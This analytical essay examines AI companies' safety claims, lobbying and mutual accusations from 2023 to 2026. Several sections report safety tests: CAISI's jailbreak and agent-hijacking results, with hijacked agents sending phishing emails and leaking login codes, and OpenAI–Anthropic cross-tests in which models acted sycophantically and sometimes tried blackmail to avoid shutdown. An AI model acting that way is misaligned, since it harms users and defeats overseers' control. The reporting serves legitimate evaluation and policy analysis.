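*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarizes early signatories' reasons for signing. Each signatory approved the summary of their own views. Many were worried about the speed of the competition between companies, and comparatively few expected AI to wipe out humanity. The project was small, and people asked about their motives tend to give reasons that reflect well on them. But the answers fit the rest of the evidence. A professor who signed because companies were racing had no obvious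 reason to care which company fell behind.

No laboratory announced a pause, and leaders whose companies would have been slowed by one rejected the idea. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning no company would stop unless it knew the others would. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, called it "not plausibly implementable". Both had a commercial reason to object, but Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also thought a pause made no sense, because the research would go on in China.

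### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that an agency be created to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. He also told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

The proposal looked like a clear case of a leading company asking for rules that would hold back its competitors, since OpenAI had the best model and could afford lawyers and testers. But a few days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. Critics and defenders of the plan were partly talking about different companies. A high threshold would have spared nearly every small developer in 2023, and would also have caught any that became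 good enough to threaten OpenAI, just as the threat became serious.

OpenAI was less keen on regulation in Europe. That June, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act, arguing in 2022 that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, though he withdrew the remark within days. A company can consistently want one kind of rule and oppose another, but outsiders can learn little from its general support for regulation until there is a specific text to support.

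### LeCun's and Ng's accusations

On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of computing's Turing Award, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". His post, which DailyAI reproduced, was a reply to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Three days later, governments and AI companies met for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

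He also argued that scientists who talked about extinction were helping lobbyists who wanted to stop people from openly publishing AI research and models. If the lobbyists succeeded, he said, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the AI systems through which people get nearly all their information, which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. He thought this catastrophe was more likely than the one Tegmark feared. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports his complaint that distant dangers distract people from present ones, such as the exploitation of workers. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he thought it arrogant of the leading companies to suggest that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. The forum thread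 *Regulate Us!* quotes him as writing that most of his academic colleagues supported open research and did not believe the doomsday scenarios.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group and taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review that month. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were encouraging fear of human extinction. Lobbyists then used that fear, he said, to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He thought licensing AI was a terrible idea.

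Both accusers, LeCun and Ng, had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which had released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in July 2023. A licensing rule would have threatened Meta's strategy of releasing models openly. As Zuckerberg explained in 2024, Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it could give them away and weaken companies that did. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies, which benefit from free models. However, LeCun had believed in open research long before Llama, and he continued to dismiss the doomsday scenarios after he left Meta at the end of 2025. Meta's commitment proved less firm. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly, citing safety as a reason.

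Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that Google was seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and the longer-term danger of systems that people can't control. He argued that work on the last had to begin early because it would be too late once dangerous systems were about to arrive. This answers the claim that the fear is foolish better than the claim about lobbying. Google's written record was a better defense against the lobbying claim. In June 2023 it had told the US government that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, advised by a standards agency, rather than create a single new AI regulator. Hassabis, one of the three men LeCun named, therefore worked for a company that had opposed the kind of agency Altman wanted.

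Hinton offered himself as a counterexample to Ng's claim. He had left his job at Google to warn about extinction, which is hard to explain as a large company's scheme. LeCun would reply that sincere scientists can still be useful to lobbyists, as Yandle's Baptists were to the bootleggers. Both points can be true, but they leave open what the companies were asking governments for in private.

### What researchers found about company lobbying

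Lobbying is mostly private, which makes the interviews by Wei and colleagues useful here. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and campaign groups in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers gave each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

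| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, events and ordinary lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and steering university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
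| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, close ties with journalists | 7 |

LeCun was right about the amount of lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry employed 85 percent of them. His claim about the purpose of the lobbying has less support. Only three of the paper's interviews mentioned companies using policy to hurt competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, because that cost already kept newcomers out. The arguments interviewees usually heard from companies were that regulation would stifle innovation or mean losing the race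 with China.

Some interviewees did describe self-interested support for rules. A former congressional staff member said a large company might want the law to require what the company already did, which would raise its competitors' costs but not its own. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They question the motives of some accusers too, including LeCun and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

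The sample was small and not random, and the experts were reporting impressions. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, partly because there was so little of it. Later work has not settled the matter. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, and its case would be stronger if technology companies regularly used regulation to shut out competitors. Yet it concedes that they have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades, and treats other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, as a greater concern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the danger to officials' lack of expertise, which the dominant companies have, along with a stake in the rules. Their influence can grow without anyone exaggerating a danger, and it could make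 rules too weak as easily as too strict.

By early 2024, the two sides' views led to rival predictions. The leading laboratories would welcome a strict safety law if LeCun and Ng were right, but would try to weaken or stop it if most of Wei and colleagues' experts were right.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from an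 attack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. The bill covered any company that did business in California, even if it moved out of the state.

| Company or person | Public position by August 2024 | What the bill would have cost | Did the position match the interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules instead | Audits, published plans and the risk of state lawsuits | Yes, if its interest was to avoid costs; no, if it was to burden rivals |
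| Google | Opposed; also preferred federal rules | The same, but small beside its revenue | As for OpenAI |
| Meta | Opposed; said the bill would discourage open releases | The same, plus possible liability for harm done with models that others had modified | Yes, clearly |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Less than for others, since it already had a published safety policy | Mostly |
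| Musk | Supported | The same duties for xAI, a younger company with less safety work in place | No, as far as costs go |

The simple form of the capture theory fails here, because two of the three men LeCun had named worked for companies that opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Wiener pointed out that the letter did not object to any particular provision. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it when it was proposed. LeCun and Ng also opposed the bill, as OpenAI and Google did.

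A defender of the capture theory has two fairly good replies. The first is that a company that sells across the country has reason to prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, though this preference was also convenient in 2024, when Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon. The second and better reply is that SB 1047 exempted almost all small developers and put its costs on the companies that supposedly wanted regulation. Their opposition shows that they did not want every strict law. They might still have liked a licensing system that burdened newcomers more than established companies, but no American legislature has come close enough to passing one to test this.

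The theory fits Meta and Anthropic better. Meta could not control what people did with models they had downloaded, so a duty of care threatened it more than it did companies that kept their models on their own servers. Its opposition to the bill was therefore predictable. Anthropic resembles the company that the former congressional staff member described. In September 2023 it had published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and the bill would have pushed its competitors towards a similar policy.

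But Anthropic's support for the bill was lukewarm. In July it asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and Wiener accepted several of its requests. Both changes made the bill less burdensome for OpenAI and Google as well. On 21 August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. A company trying to use the bill against its rivals would presumably have asked for a stronger one and supported it more confidently.

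Musk's support for SB 1047 is the hardest position to explain by competitive motives. On 26 August 2024 he posted that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was then assembling one of the world's largest groups of AI chips in Memphis, and a model trained on it would soon have crossed the bill's threshold. Unlike the 2023 pause, the law would have imposed costs on his company, so his support for it is better evidence that he meant what he said about regulation. But he also stood to gain. He had sued OpenAI earlier that month, and its opposition to a safety law helped him portray it as having abandoned its principles. Posting on his own website also took much less effort than the letters and meetings through which the other companies tried to change or stop the bill.

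The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. His objection was nearly the opposite of Ng's fear for small developers. Most of the large companies had asked for this result, but that does not prove that they caused it. Prominent academics and members of Congress had also urged a veto, and Newsom signed several narrower AI bills that month.

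### Meta asks California to stop OpenAI

OpenAI was meanwhile planning to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, no longer under the nonprofit's control. On 12 December 2024 Meta asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. According to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), Meta warned that the conversion would set a dangerous precedent by letting start-ups enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable. Meta also called the conversion "wrong" and noted that OpenAI had raised billions of dollars as a nonprofit, according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*. Musk had asked a court to stop the conversion two weeks earlier, and Meta told Bonta that Musk was well placed to represent the interests of Californians.

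The letter was about charity law and fair competition, with little about dangerous AI, but Meta had a clear competitive interest in it. In October OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. If Bonta had blocked the restructuring, one of Meta's main competitors would have had trouble paying for chips and staff. Meta, a for-profit company from the start, had no record of concern about whether nonprofits kept to their charitable purpose. It had also opposed a state AI safety bill that summer, and was now asking the same state to intervene against a rival.

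Meta's argument could still be checked without trusting Meta, because it rested on OpenAI's founding documents and the law governing charitable assets. When CalMatters (2025) covered the dispute in January, Californian foundations and charities, which had no AI products to sell, were making much the same case and pressing Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control, and that October the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a restructuring on those terms, with added conditions on safety. Although they did not grant Meta's request to block the conversion, they took the concern seriously.

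## Accusations in 2025 and what outside tests showed

As with Meta's letter about OpenAI, outsiders could check several of the 2025 accusations, because those accusations were about how a rival's models behaved and anyone could run the models. Other accusations were about what the head of a company secretly wanted, which no one could check by running a model.

### Amodei and OpenAI on DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched the reasoning model OpenAI was selling. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

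In an interview dated 5 February on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast about China and technology, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei whether he had a message for DeepSeek. Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks at all against producing such information. He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, but said that models might be within a year or so.

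Amodei stood to gain a lot if listeners took DeepSeek seriously as a threat. According to ChinaTalk's transcript, he described DeepSeek as a new competitor to the few American companies that could build frontier models. Citing safety, he also recommended that the United States stop selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still allowed to export there. If American companies were two years ahead, he said, they might be able to spend six months of that lead making their systems safe, whereas in an even race nobody could risk slowing down. Altman and Anthropic's founders had used much the same argument to justify starting their laboratories.

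His remark that current models were not yet dangerous makes the accusation more credible, since someone who only wanted to frighten people would have left it out. But he gave no scores and did not name the models he was comparing, so listeners could not check the result.

Chinese commentators noticed that Amodei had a stake in the matter. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes one who agreed that AI safety was important but warned of people using it as "a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another reported that many X users, tired of Claude refusing their requests, thought Amodei had accidentally promoted DeepSeek by warning that its model refused nothing.

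OpenAI went further in proposals it sent to the White House in March. It called DeepSeek state-controlled, said the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and suggested that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese models that created security risks. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest, since DeepSeek was giving away a model comparable to one OpenAI sold. OpenAI also used the proposals to ask for relief from U.S. state AI laws, even as it sought restrictions on its competitor.

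### The US government tests DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI tested them on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

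Two of the tests concern safety. In the first, CAISI sent the models plainly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The second tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. As one example of the underlying rates, Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the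 American models.

CAISI was not a neutral tester. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a comparison with "adversary AI" that showed American AI "dominates". However, DeepSeek's models are free to download, so anyone who doubted the 94 percent figure could try a jailbreak themselves, which gave CAISI a good reason to get its figures right.

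The choice of models matters more than the agency's politics. In January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried an automated jailbreak on R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it worked on all 50. But the same attack worked 96 percent of the time on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and 86 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 26 percent on OpenAI's newer o1-preview. CAISI's comparison included no model from Meta. Including one might have made the gap look less like a difference between China and America and more like a difference in how hard companies had worked on getting their models to refuse harmful requests.

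CAISI also left out V3.2, which DeepSeek had released that same week, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against V3.2 and 45 percent of the time against its variant V3.2-Speciale. These tests used different attacks from CAISI's, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But the almost fivefold difference between two DeepSeek models shows that "DeepSeek is unsafe" is too broad a claim.

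CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers. DeepSeek's own app might have behaved differently, because a company can filter requests before they reach the model. In its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI acknowledged that tests of a developer's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

None of the published figures from September 2025 was about biological weapons, the subject of Amodei's claim. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* reports that R1 was 3.5 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. That research came from Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so had its own commercial interest. Better evidence came in July 2026, when CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2,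 a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the test, but many more than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether the models answered and in how much detail, so the results don't show whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone make a weapon.

Amodei was therefore probably right that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but it is less clear how much this mattered. As CAISI notes, people can remove the refusals from any open-weight model they run themselves, so a refusal rate mostly measures how easily a casual user can get harmful help. The danger from a determined attacker depends on how much the model knows, and Amodei had said that the models of early 2025 did not yet know enough to be dangerous.

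OpenAI's suggestion that Beijing might use DeepSeek's models to do harm has less support. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, which is censorship and propaganda but not sabotage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that may be more worrying. R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap.

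The government could have given the public some of this evidence much sooner. The former State Department official who wrote the Just Security article, and who favours restrictions on Chinese AI, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Meanwhile, people who wanted to know about R1's safety had to rely on its competitors and on security companies.

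### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

In January 2025 OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had copied its work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. When Schneider asked Amodei about this, Amodei said he had not looked closely at the evidence and could not say whether the claim was accurate. Agreeing would have served his interests, so his answer is slight evidence of his honesty.

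To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. OpenAI's complaint struck many people as odd because several publishers were suing it for training on their work without permission.

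Anthropic made more specific accusations in 2026. In February it said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Anthropic argued that copied models would probably lack the originals' safeguards, which would make distillation a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

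On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies backed the companies' accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies describe grey-market intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and whole teams sharing premium subscriptions. They call distillation the core of the developers' strategy.

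The agencies had access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but their account of DeepSeek contains a mistake. They allege that DeepSeek copied from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes two models released after that period: OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Most of the 12 came out after R1 did. DeepSeek published updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have carelessly described a longer campaign. The mistake does not refute the charge, but it is a reason to want to see the records behind it.

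The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the value of the data DeepSeek took from others. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only V3's final training, not earlier research, so people who treated it as the full cost of building the model had misread it.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek partly explains how it trained V3. The company says it trained the base version only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not intentionally include such text in the last phase of that training. Even if this is true, the agencies could still be right, because developers usually add reasoning examples at a later stage.

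China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also used, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry was thus denying that Chinese companies did what the agencies describe while also arguing that it would be acceptable if they had. It also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In private talks that July, NDTV reported, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

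The Reuters investigation is the closest to a neutral account. Its reporters read more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement. They also reported that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful chips. That makes it doubtful that copying alone explains how good Chinese models have become. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best American models tended to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

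The American officials' stated worry was mostly about competition. Nick Andersen, the acting head of one of the three agencies, urged companies to stop distillation campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Competition is a legitimate concern for a government, but it differs from Amodei's complaint about biological weapons, because a copied model could be safe and DeepSeek could have built an unsafe one without copying.

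### xAI's missing safety report

The criticism of xAI in July 2025 was easier to check, because much of it was about a missing system card. On 8 July xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism. He said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's conduct reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google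 had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models beforehand and documented what they found.

Barak and Marks both worked for companies that would gain if customers avoided Grok. The US Defense Department had just awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the four were also competing for the government's trust. But Barak and Marks were researchers speaking for themselves, and they mentioned their employers or their employers' faults. Anyone could also quickly confirm that xAI had published no system card. Their suggestion that xAI had done no testing had less support. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

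xAI published a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It described the company's tests and its filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. A report on the next version, Grok 4.1, carries the date 17 November 2025 in the address that *SAGE* (2026), a paper on AI safeguards, gives for it. That was the day xAI released the model. In this second report the company disclosed that Grok 4.1 was more often dishonest and sycophantic in tests than Grok 4 had been.

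The criticism may have led to this improvement, but so may European law. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and two days earlier xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. Within months, Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, despite both the criticism and the reports.

The companies whose staff criticized xAI also had lapses. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, weeks before publishing the system card. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, weeks late. Anthropic published a long system card with Claude Opus 4 in May, but the previous autumn it had admitted finishing one round of tests three days later than its policy required. These lapses were mostly smaller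 than xAI's, although Google's was similar in kind.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, asked a panel of experts to grade the companies' safety practices twice in 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | F | D |
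| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- |

According to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the panel finished the first round before xAI released Grok 4, so the missing system card did not affect xAI's D. The second round, published in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence collected up to 8 November. xAI had published its report on Grok 4 by then, but its grade stayed at D. Musk had given the institute money, so any favouritism by the panel would presumably have benefited him.

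The grades support the critics' view that xAI did worse than their own employers, but not the idea that those employers were doing well. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, reached similar conclusions that July, when it scored Anthropic's risk management at 35 percent and xAI's at 18 percent. The failing grades for Chinese companies call for more caution because, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out, it was scoring self-governance and information-sharing, which are less common in Chinese companies, and China already had regulations for advanced AI. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for its plans to prevent the worst risks, and the reviewers found that the public reassurances of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct.

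### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, shortly before their researchers criticized xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They published separate reports on 27 August.

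OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3 in some tests, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The models differed most clearly on factual questions they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered far more and got more wrong. OpenAI thus reported a fault in its own products, though some customers might prefer it to frequent refusals.

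Anthropic tested the models in simulated conversations and tasks, many of them run by an AI model that played a user trying to get the tested model to misbehave. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with obvious misuse, including drug production and planning terrorist attacks. But o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, and in some conversations models from both companies eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional. Given a strong incentive and an easy opportunity, all the models, including Anthropic's own, at least sometimes tried to blackmail people in the simulation to avoid being shut down.

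These reports are more informative than either company's public accusations. They describe particular behaviours under stated conditions, and each company reported results that helped its competitor. Anthropic said that an OpenAI model was better behaved than its best Claude model, which it would not have done if it had only wanted to discredit OpenAI. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish, which discouraged exaggeration.

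The exercise had weaknesses. Each company used tests it had developed on its own models, and those tests may have been better at finding familiar faults than new ones. The companies chose what to test and what to publish, and both had an interest in showing governments that the industry could check itself. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing the models that did worst.

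Cooperation also depended on access that either company could withdraw. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. It said it would still allow access for safety tests. In 2026, Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, which would need firmer rules on access.

### Huang accuses Amodei of wanting control

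At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei had recently predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

Amodei answered on a podcast on 30 July. The host raised the claim that he thought only he could build AI safely and so wanted to control the industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never said anything like it (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Anthropic added that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Nvidia replied with its own accusation, that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe.

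Amodei and Huang were partly arguing about different things. Amodei denied having made a statement, and nobody has produced a quotation of him making it. Huang was describing what he took to be Amodei's real belief. Anthropic's history gives Huang's view some support, since its founders did think they would be more careful than others, but that is a much weaker belief than thinking Anthropic should be the only AI company.

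Huang and Amodei each had a large stake in export rules. The US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, and Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would allow the sales again. Amodei had argued in February against allowing them. Anthropic relied heavily on chips from Amazon and Google, so tighter controls would have done it little harm and slowed its Chinese competitors. Huang could profit from making Amodei look like a monopolist, and Amodei could profit from the policy Huang was attacking.

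In the spring of 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had taken chips into China in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales", but customs officers had reported cases of both kinds. In December, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. This supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling was a real problem, but it does not show whether Amodei wanted to control the industry.

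No test of Claude or an Nvidia chip could have settled that question either. A test can show that a model helps with a phishing attack, but the result is the same whether the person who ordered the test was public-spirited or greedy. Outsiders can learn what someone wants only by looking at what he does when his principles and interests conflict. Amodei made a similar point in the July interview when he called for "more people willing to go against their interest".

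By that standard the evidence on Amodei is fairly good but mixed. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and one of its executives put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But the policy also kept its products away from competitors who might copy them. In November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave Amodei a reason to drop the subject of chips, but *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) shows that Anthropic was still asking for tighter controls the following July. Nvidia's investment suggests that Huang either did not see Amodei as much of a threat to the industry or expected to make money anyway.

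Amodei also judged other people's motives. In the same interview, he said he had left OpenAI because safety work fails under leaders who are not sincere or honest. He did not name Altman, but most listeners probably knew whom he meant. Outsiders could not check this remark by testing ChatGPT, just as they could not check Huang's by testing Claude.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

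Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported much of the administration's AI policy and preferred a single federal standard to many state laws. He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that Governor Newsom had signed in September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

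The text of SB 53, which outsiders can check, is evidence against Sacks's claim about start-ups. The law exempts small companies from most of its costs, so it would be a poor way to raise their expenses. Like SB 1047, it could still have helped Anthropic against its large competitors, but Sacks's claim was about start-ups. His claim about the "frenzy" is also doubtful. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, hiring and other subjects on which Anthropic had little to say.

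Such checks cannot show whether Clark's fear was genuine. He had worried publicly about the misuse of AI since at least the release of GPT-2, before Anthropic existed, which makes it less likely that he invented the fear to serve the company. Anthropic's lobbyists could still have found the fear useful.

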